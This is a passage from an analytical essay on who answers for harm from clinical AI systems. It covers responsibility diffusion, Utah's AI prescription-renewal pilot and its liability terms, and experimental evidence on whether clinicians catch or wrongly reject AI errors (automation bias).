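Bleher and Braun take a position between these two. They accept that responsibility gaps can occur but deny that learning systems make them inevitable. They argue that these systems cause diffusion of responsibility, in which people could hold several parties responsible but have not settled on any of them. A gap appears when people manage this diffusion badly.

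The term comes from social psychology, where the usual example is the bystander effect. Several people see an emergency, each assumes someone else will deal with it, and nobody does. Plenty of people could take responsibility, which is almost the reverse of the situation Matthias describes.

Responsibility in hospitals was already spread out before learning systems arrived. Bleher and Braun explain that in a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for her department, and the management is responsible for staff and equipment. The patient can also sue the attending physician personally for malpractice. Depending on the contracts, any or all of them may be held responsible for a bad result. A new system adds more parties who could be responsible, but it also gives the hospital a reason to review the arrangement and perhaps make it fairer.

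### The digital tumour board

Bleher and Braun's main example is a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. In an ordinary tumour board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to agree on a patient's treatment plan. The digital version is a neural network that Yang and colleagues trained on records of past patients and the treatments their physicians chose. It compares a new patient's data with those records, scores each option for radiation, surgery or systemic therapy (drugs that act throughout the body), and lists similar past cases. Bleher and Braun admit that it isn't clear how it would work in daily practice.

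The score estimates how likely physicians would have been to choose each treatment. A high score for surgery therefore means that doctors have usually operated on patients like this one. That is some evidence that surgery is right for her, but it is not a prediction that she will do well. If a clinician reads the score as a prediction of how she will do, whoever labelled the screen may be partly at fault.

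Suppose the system recommends surgery rather than radiotherapy, the clinician follows the recommendation, and the patient suffers serious harm because her general health made an operation dangerous.

To assign causal responsibility, somebody has to find out where things went wrong. The hospital may have recorded the patient's health badly, the records used to train the network may have included too few frail patients, the network may have learned the wrong pattern, or the clinician may have misread the score. Even the designers may struggle to trace the error through the network. Bleher and Braun say that if the cause is a malfunction or a security breach, responsibility may shift to the developer, the provider or the user, depending on who knew about it and who could be expected to control it.

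They want people to decide how much explanation each use requires, and don't conclude that every system has to be explainable. An inquiry into the failed operation could get quite far without an explanation from the system, by checking the patient's record and running the system again with her general health entered correctly.

On moral responsibility, Bleher and Braun note that the clinician may have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the system had always been right before. They ask whether it is fair to hold only her accountable. It probably isn't, but she has more to explain than they suggest. The system's past success was a poor reason to operate if she knew the patient was too frail for surgery, but following a system with a good record was sensible if she merely preferred a different reasonable treatment.

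Responsibility is harder to assign when the software runs correctly and the clinicians interpret it sensibly, but the old records used to train it are biased. Perhaps doctors used to give older or overweight women less effective treatment, and the network has learned to do the same. Those doctors contributed to the harm, but each was deciding about one patient and did not know that a machine would learn from the decision. The patients in those records contributed too, and it would be absurd to blame them. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls this a problem of "many hands" and "many things", because so many people and pieces of technology contribute.

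If responsibility requires being able to foresee and prevent the harm, most of those involved are not responsible. But the developer chose to train the system on past decisions and could have compared its recommendations for older and younger women, and the hospital could have asked for that comparison. If only two women in the records had a rare genetic condition, however, no test could have shown that the system failed such patients, and perhaps nobody would be to blame. The developer could still have warned that it had almost no data on them.

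**Legal responsibility.** The patient needs someone to claim against, and the system itself cannot pay compensation. Within the hospital, this could be the attending physician, the head physician or the medical director. Bleher and Braun report that European lawyers have considered extending product liability, so that manufacturers might have to withdraw a harmful system, and making users strictly liable, as drivers and pet owners are. Some have proposed treating an autonomous machine as a legal person. Changes in how people work complicate this further. For instance, a woman on chemotherapy who wears a device that sends readings to the tumour board supplies some of the data behind her own treatment.

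### How to manage it

For causal responsibility, Bleher and Braun want designers to build in ways to monitor and control the system, including ways for patients to control the use of their data. For moral responsibility, they want patients and clinicians to help design the system and decide how the hospital will use it, with an advice and feedback service afterwards.

Bleher and Braun's third proposal, for legal responsibility, is what they call fault management. The hospital would have clear standards of liability and a complaints process that tries to establish the cause of a harm. It would also give patients and clinicians a chance to have the harm acknowledged and, where possible, to forgive and be reconciled. Contributors could share the financial risk. Bleher and Braun also want hospitals to consider how much error to tolerate from people who decline to use a system or use it wrongly,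 since tolerance for human mistakes may shrink as the machines improve.

These aims are reasonable, but they leave most of the responsibility unassigned. A monitoring tool is of little use until a named person has to check it and can switch the system off. The theory may also explain too much. If every gap counts as evidence of bad management, no case could show that good management is sometimes not enough. The rare genetic condition looks like such a case as far as blame is concerned, although a well-run hospital could still compensate the patient.

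Bleher and Braun are most persuasive on timing. Before the tumour board comes into use, the hospital, the developer and the clinicians can agree who will check its recommendations for older women and who will pay if it fails. After the operation, each has a reason to blame the others.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The tumour board still leaves the decision to a clinician, but Utah has been testing a system that could eventually act before any clinician has seen the request. The system, from the health technology company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, it reviews the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or, if the case is uncertain, passes it to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change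 a dose or renew a controlled substance. State and federal laws don't technically allow software to handle prescriptions, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the pilot's phases. In the first, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the system may send renewals directly to the pharmacist, who can refer any of them to a company physician. A group of drugs can enter the second phase after 250 prescriptions in that group, if the Office approves.

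TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, physicians would have held back about 65 renewals that the system recommended. Without the review, these would have gone straight to a pharmacist. Most might have done no harm, but the physicians' caution suggests that their review was useful.

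Agreement in the other cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians were judging from the information that the system had gathered. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains what may be missing. The system relies on a record of which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. Unless it can also get the patient's health record, it may not have recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or hospital discharge notes. For example, a hospital doctor may have stopped a drug last week while the old prescription still looks active. A reviewing physician who has only the same information could miss this too.

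The Office nevertheless recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their health records. It noted that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with limited information, and that about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. This is close to the situation Matthias had in mind. The system may be most useful to people who have no doctor to check it and who might otherwise run out of their medicine.

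### Who has agreed to answer

The documents setting out Doctronic's liability conflicted at first. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining what it does in the pilot, and lets patients keep every legal remedy against it. But the company's public terms of service excluded liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot.

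The Office now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure against malpractice or cover the cost themselves. It also says every prescription is issued under the licence of a physician the company employs, "so there is an accountable practitioner behind every order." Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objected that clinicians remain professionally liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability, and it supported the state medical board's call to suspend the pilot. The Office declined to suspend it.

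This is diffusion of responsibility much as Bleher and Braun describe it. Several parties could be held responsible, the documents were inconsistent about who was, and the regulator tried to settle the question before anyone was seriously injured. The Office says on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months.

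A harmful renewal would not necessarily leave a gap in responsibility either. Suppose that in the second phase the system renews chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can upset the balance of salts in the blood, for a woman whose last blood test showed dangerously low sodium. The Office foresaw this sort of problem and proposed that the company have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and require a physician visit at 90 days. If the company ignored the proposal, it would be easy to say what it did wrong. If it had a normal test on file and her sodium fell a week later, perhaps nobody would be to blame, just as her family doctor might not have been for renewing the drug on the same test.

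Utah has also begun to allow systems that do more than renew prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that Intermountain and the University of Utah's health system have signed on. Nolla's system may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and other topical drugs. The arrangements differ from those for software that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans:

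| System | What it does | Who reviews | Who has agreed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, first phase | Recommends a renewal, which a physician approves | The physician, before the pharmacist receives it | The company and the physician named on the prescription |
| Doctronic, second phase | Approves routine renewals | The pharmacist, who can refer a renewal to a company physician | The company and a named physician, who may not have seen the request |
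| Nolla | Diagnoses mild acne and recommends treatment | A clinician, at least to begin with | The company and the physician named on the prescription |
| Software that reorders scans | Moves flagged scans up the list | A radiologist reads each scan, but often nobody reviews the order | Nobody in particular, unless the hospital has named someone |

### Triage that nobody sees

When software moves some scans up a radiologist's reading list, other patients wait longer, even though the radiologist will eventually read every scan. If each scan takes five minutes to read and the software moves six flagged scans ahead of an unflagged one, the patient with the unflagged scan waits another half an hour. He and the radiologist may not know why.

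A stroke patient who needs t-PA to dissolve a clot should have no blood on his brain scan, so software that looks only for bleeds will correctly leave the scan unflagged. If the hospital orders the reading list by flags alone, he will wait behind patients with flagged scans while the clot damages his brain. The software has made no error, and neither has the radiologist who reads his scan promptly when it reaches her. The fault lies with whoever set up the list without giving suspected strokes priority.

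If the hospital had a sensible rule and a patient was harmed because others were more urgent, it would be harder to find fault with anyone. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and that letting people accept these gaps is one advantage of autonomous machines. That has some appeal for a doctor who would otherwise have to choose between two patients and live with the choice. But a hospital that uses software to prioritize patients has still chosen the rule. It should be able to tell the patient what the rule was and the reasons for it, even if it owes him no admission of fault.

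### Whether the tool view survives

The tool view applies to the first phase in Utah, since a physician sees each request and can refuse it. In the second phase, the view's third premise is false for any renewal that goes straight to the pharmacist, because the physician hasn't spoken to the patient, learned anything the system missed or had a chance to reject the advice. The argument that the clinician is accountable because she made the decision therefore doesn't apply. Such renewals would refute the claim that a clinician keeps ultimate responsibility for the decision however the system is used, but they don't refute the original argument, which was about clinicians who use a system to help them decide.

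The other two premises still hold. The system can't be held accountable, and whoever uses an instrument is accountable for its use. In the second phase, the main user is the company, which runs the system and charges for the renewals. A pharmacist who notices a problem and does nothing also owes an explanation.

A defender of the tool view might argue that the physician is a user too, because the Office says that physicians approve refills either directly or through a protocol they set. This is partly right. A doctor who writes a standing order for nurses is accountable for it even when she is absent. Likewise, a physician who let the system renew chlorthalidone without a recent blood test would have to justify that rule. But if the company attached her name to a rule she had no say in, the patient would know whom to complain about but would have little evidence of who was at fault. She could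 also lose her licence over a renewal she never saw, a penalty the company does not face because it has no medical licence.

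## Whether clinicians catch the system's errors

A physician who reads every recommendation before anyone acts on it can better answer for the result than one whose name goes on renewals she never sees. But her review protects patients only if she notices bad advice often enough. Researchers usually test this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how many follow it. They are looking for automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

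However, a clinician who follows wrong advice is not always biased. If the system has a good record and she has nothing else to go on, her mistake is reasonable. Researchers often count such mistakes together with those of clinicians who overlooked an obvious contradiction, so their figures are hard to use as a measure of fault.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product, though no such product existed. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

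| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. But the researchers didn't compare them with radiologists reading without the system, as Diagnostic Imaging pointed out, so the figures don't show how many of those mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

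Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than in clinical use. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but not how much harm this does in routine screening. If the very experienced radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, but the software was wrong only 5 per cent of the time, they would be right about 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent if it was never wrong. That is a small loss, but a woman whose mammogram came with a wrong suggestion would be no safer than in the experiment. She might be less safe, because a radiologist who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one.

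Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without software. On some scans, the software marked a harmless variation in the shape of a vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as clear without the software and only 23 per cent with it. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern makes sense, because the software points at a particular vessel and someone who has seen many harmless variations can recognise one.

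Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, argue that experts are no less prone to complacency than amateurs, because complacency is partly a learned habit. The mammogram and aneurysm experiments suggest that this is too strong, since experience reduced the effect in one and apparently removed it in the other. A hospital would still be unwise to assume that its senior staff are immune.

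Incorrect advice may mislead clinicians about as much whether it comes from software or from a human expert. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. But people would ask a human consultant, and not the software, to account for the advice.

### Whether explanations expose a bad model

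Critics of opaque systems hope that clinicians will catch more errors if they can see what a model relied on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants reviewed written cases and chest X-rays of patients in acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

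Participants assessed two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model and three with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps may have reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the result was also compatible with no benefit.

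The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of the heatmaps showed the model attending to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed the highlighted bone and realised that it had nothing to do with pneumonia could have distrusted the prediction, even without guessing that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. Few seem to have distrusted it, perhaps because nobody had taught them to read a heatmap as evidence against a model.

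The ordinary model helped clinicians much less than the biased ones hurt them. On these figures, a model without heatmaps would stop being useful on average if about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way. With heatmaps, the limit would be about one in three. So explanations could be worth having even if they rarely help clinicians notice an error, although the estimates are too uncertain to rely much on this difference.

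A smaller experiment with brain scans also found little benefit from explaining a model's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a map of what had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant, and some of it might have come from looking at the scan again, because the neurosurgeons saw the map last.

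### Faulty advice from language models

Newer experiments use language models, which produce fluent written advice. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using these models and judging their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

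*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5 per cent of the time in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. Participants did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

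This shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to let a hospital assume its doctors will catch the system's mistakes. The training may still have helped, since everyone had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, changed what physicians saw on the screen. In it, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light that the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

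Whether a doctor catches an error therefore depends partly on who designs her screen. But the warning light may work less well in practice, because the researchers used known errors, which other models may spot more easily than mistakes those models would make themselves. The light will be green if all three models make the same mistake.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, describes research in which physicians deferred more to the model's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The transplant physician who feared becoming lazy was right to make up her own mind before consulting the system. A hospital could require this of everyone by hiding the output until the clinician has entered a first opinion, though this would use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

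All of these trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* observes that most randomised research on language models in diagnosis does the same. A physician reading a written case can't ask the patient another question or notice that he looks much sicker than his results suggest. In a clinic she could do both, but she would also have interruptions and a full waiting room, so it is hard to say whether she would catch more errors there or fewer.

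*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides a little evidence from real consultations. It compared doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot with notes on patients who had not. A statistical classifier could barely tell them apart, which is some evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would look much the same whether the doctors had checked the chatbot's output carefully or ignored it, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake.

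### Errors that nobody planted

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a real model that made its own errors, so the researchers did not have to plant any. First, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made many errors on the others. Both times, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

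The estimate matters because a common form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates that a sample meets that threshold when it doesn't, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The model made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The results were less encouraging when the experts judged whether a sample was above or below the 25 per cent line. They switched sides to agree with the model in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

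Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, similar to the 6 to 11 per cent in earlier research. But the 560 assessments include those in which the model was right and could not have misled anyone in this way, so the chance of being misled by a wrong prediction must have been higher than 7 per cent. On the other hand, people often give a different estimate when they see the same image again. Nobody repeated the task without the model, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

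Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points, but with so few cases the increase could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that the experts moved further towards the model's estimates overall when they were short of time. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the experiment, cautions that pathologists at work are under pressure from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown. The experts also had no clinical information about the patients and may have been less careful than usual.

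In their final estimates, the experts gave their own earlier figure a weight of about 0.55 and the model's figure about 0.44. This could be sensible, because the average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually better than either. An expert who averages will sometimes move away from a correct answer but will be closer to the truth most of the time. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the model's poor estimates, although by less.

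*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites research from real care on electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood. The clinicians evidently caught most of the errors, so they did much better than the radiologists did with the mammograms. A doctor who doubts the computer's reading can check the trace itself, and most doctors have learned how.

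### When no warning appears

A system can also mislead a clinician by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Without prompts, the median reader found 71 per cent of the cancers that the software missed, compared with 39 per cent with prompts. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

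The experiment was small, and the researchers chose the cases to include an unusual number of errors. Still, it is especially a problem for the tool view. The readers could find most of these cancers unaided, but the software had flagged nothing where the cancers were, so there was no advice to reject. Being able to overrule the software could help them only if they kept searching as if it were switched off.

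Some faults don't show up in any single case. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff about sepsis, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A nurse could tell that many alerts were false, but she was unlikely to realise how many episodes the program missed, because nobody would have told her when a patient developed sepsis without triggering an alert. The hospital was in a much better position than she was to count the missed episodes.

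### Patients who do better anyway

The planted errors might suggest that clinicians should not use these systems at all, but some large trials point the other way. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the standard way, by two readers. Sánchez summarises the results:

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
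| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had about 44 per cent fewer readings to do. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could have been due to chance, but the result was good evidence that AI support did not let more cancers through. The trial was not designed to show whether fewer women died of breast cancer, or whether some received treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them.

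MASAI is strong evidence for using the software in that screening programme, but much weaker evidence that radiologists catch the software's errors, because a trial that counts cancers doesn't show who found them or who nearly missed them. Suppose the software led radiologists to 20 cancers they would have missed and distracted them from five they would have found. The women would be better off overall, even if the radiologists had not corrected a single error. The trial could therefore justify a hospital's purchase of the software without showing that its radiologists can answer for everything the software does.

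Results were similar in colonoscopy. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients when software marked suspicious spots in real time and in 40.4 per cent when it did not. The doctor can look closely at a marked spot and decide whether it is an adenoma. Sánchez hypothesises that clinicians benefit most when output is this easy to check, and least when checking a diagnosis takes as much reasoning as making one. This fits most of the results here. Doctors reading electrocardiograms could check the trace, and experts looking at aneurysms could check the vessel.

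### Correct advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians can also fail by distrusting a system that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and randomly gave half the physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

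Physicians would probably have done much better by copying GPT-4's answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that some asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test either explanation. The trial is now old for a study of these models. A later trial in which physicians received information in stages found a modest benefit from GPT-4.

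Clinicians in the other experiments also rejected correct advice. When the suggested BI-RADS category was correct, the radiologists in the mammogram experiment chose a different one about a fifth of the time. The pathologists mostly kept their answers on the same side of the 25 per cent threshold when the model's answer fell on the other side, whether the model was right or wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion and warns of it alongside automation bias.

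Clinicians who reject a lot of advice are therefore not necessarily catching errors. A doctor who ignored the system completely would never follow a wrong recommendation, but her patients would gain nothing from the right ones. To judge how well clinicians supervise a system, researchers have to count both the bad advice they reject and the good advice they accept. The radiologist who dismissed the flag before the patient received t-PA rejected good advice, a mistake that has been studied less than following bad advice.

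### Skill after months with the software

A clinician's ability to catch errors might also decline as she gets used to the system. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres, which Sánchez reviews. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced detection software, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

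This was an observational study without random assignment, so the patients who had colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived might have differed from those who came before. The season or another change at the centres might also have contributed to the decline. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just looking less carefully, or whether the decline would last.

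If the decline is real, a hospital that relies on its doctors to check the software has a problem, because routine use would weaken the skill they need to check it. Patients could still do better overall while the software was working, since it helps doctors find more adenomas. But they would be at greater risk if it failed, and it would be unfair to judge a doctor by the skill she had before the hospital introduced it.

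### Blame for a mistake that most experts make

Under the test that Smith and colleagues use, it is fair to blame a clinician for a harm only if a reasonable person in her position could have foreseen it. If most competent clinicians using the same system would have missed the same error, missing it is weak evidence that she was careless.

A missed cancer is weak evidence of carelessness when careful readers often miss it too, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one reader in ten is careless with a given mammogram, and that careless readers always miss the cancer. If careful readers miss it 60 per cent of the time, roughly as the British readers did when the software had also missed it, then only about 16 per cent of the readers who miss it were careless. If careful readers miss it just 5 per cent of the time, the proportion is about 69 per cent. An inquiry that inferred carelessness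 from the missed cancer alone would therefore be wrong about 84 per cent of the time in the first case and 31 per cent in the second.

A common mistake can still be blameworthy. If most of the doctors on a ward fail to wash their hands, each of them is at fault. Blame depends on whether people make the mistake despite taking care. The British readers had a researcher recording their eye movements and every reason to concentrate, but they still looked less at the cancers that the software had missed. Someone might say that they should have tried harder, since they could find most of the cancers without the software. But it would be harsh to expect a radiologist near the end of a long list to do better than they did.

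A clinician may not know that the software is affecting her. Saadeh and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall but was linked to nearly half of the errors they still made. In interviews, all of the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. Clinicians can't easily correct for an influence they don't believe is there. Once a clinician's hospital has told her about the effect and asked her to read each scan before she looks at the flags, she has much less excuse for skipping that step.

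Some clinicians reach the right answer but then follow the system's wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee doctors categorised breast images and chose what to do next, sometimes with a misleading risk estimate. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A doctor who does this has more to explain than one who never saw the problem, because her plan contradicts her own reading. She might have a good explanation if the system had usually been right when its estimate differed from her reading. A trainee may also have felt that she lacked the authority to override the estimate, in which case her supervisor should have told her how to handle such conflicts.

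The evidence that reduces the clinician's blame makes it harder to excuse the hospital and the developer, who can read it too. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that it is unsustainable to make clinicians carry the whole liability for systems that they can't interpret. It is also unsustainable for systems that clinicians could check in principle but, on the evidence, often won't. A hospital that names its radiologists as the safeguard should find out how often they catch the software's errors, for instance by slipping old scans with known mistakes into their test sessions. If they catch one in three, the hospital needs another safeguard and should say so before a patient is harmed.

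## Whether sole accountability makes clinicians more careful

Hospitals could also try to get clinicians to catch more errors by telling them that they alone will answer for mistakes. If the practical defence of sole accountability is right, clinicians would then check the system's advice more carefully.

An economic model by Xiao (2026) gives the prediction some support. In the model, an online medical service sets its physicians' share of the liability, and the physicians choose between AI-assisted and independent diagnosis. They diagnose independently once their share is high enough. This threshold is lower when a mistake would do more damage, and higher when independent diagnosis takes more effort.

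As an invented example, suppose a mistake costs $200,000 and an independent diagnosis prevents one mistake in every 10,000 patients, saving an average of $20 per patient. If the extra work takes $10 worth of the physician's time, she benefits from doing it only if she would pay more than half of the damages. If a mistake cost $400,000, that threshold would fall to a quarter. But if AI-assisted diagnosis were safer, a physician who feared liability would do better to rely on it, however large her share. In Xiao's model, the service also does best by keeping physicians' share below the threshold, so a company that wrote the contract might not choose terms that led physicians to make their own diagnoses.

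### An experiment with 96 physicians

Liu and Wu (2026) tested the prediction directly in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians through a Chinese online platform, which randomly assigned them to four groups. After excluding nine who failed attention checks, they analyzed data from 96 physicians, 24 in each group.

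Each physician worked through ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, she gave a diagnosis and rated her confidence in it. She then saw a diagnosis and supporting reasons from GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI. If the two diagnoses differed, she could revise hers.

The groups differed in what they read on screen about responsibility. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that she shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", saw cues about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no rule about responsibility. The brackets in the table give 95 per cent intervals, which are a rough range for the true difference.

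| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control, in percentage points | Calibration gap | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 | +0.043 (−0.038 to +0.124) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 | +0.233 (+0.139 to +0.326) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 | −0.110 (−0.179 to −0.040) |

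The calibration gap is the difference between a physician's confidence and her accuracy, so a lower figure is better. Liu and Wu converted the confidence ratings from a 1-to-7 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. A physician who averaged 0.8 in confidence and got six of the ten cases right would have a gap of 0.2.

The figures make sense only if Liu and Wu compared averages in this way. If they had scored each case separately, a gap of 0.040 would mean that physicians were nearly certain of their right answers and had almost no confidence in their wrong ones, which they would presumably have changed. Because the gap compares averages, a physician can have a gap of zero without knowing which of her answers are wrong.

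Even as a comparison of averages, 0.040 is surprisingly low. If a physician is 70 per cent confident in every answer and has a 70 per cent chance of being right each time, luck alone will produce an average gap of about 0.11 over ten cases. The accuracy figures are easier to trust.

### Why the result troubles both sides

Defenders of sole accountability would have expected the physicians with full responsibility to do better than the control group, but those physicians did not do detectably better. Liu and Wu say that this contradicts the "captain of the ship" doctrine, the legal idea that the doctor in charge answers for the whole team. That claim is too strong, because the doctrine could be a fair way to decide who pays even if it has no effect on how carefully doctors work. The interval also allows for nearly one more or one fewer correct diagnosis in every ten cases. With groups this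 small, the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points.

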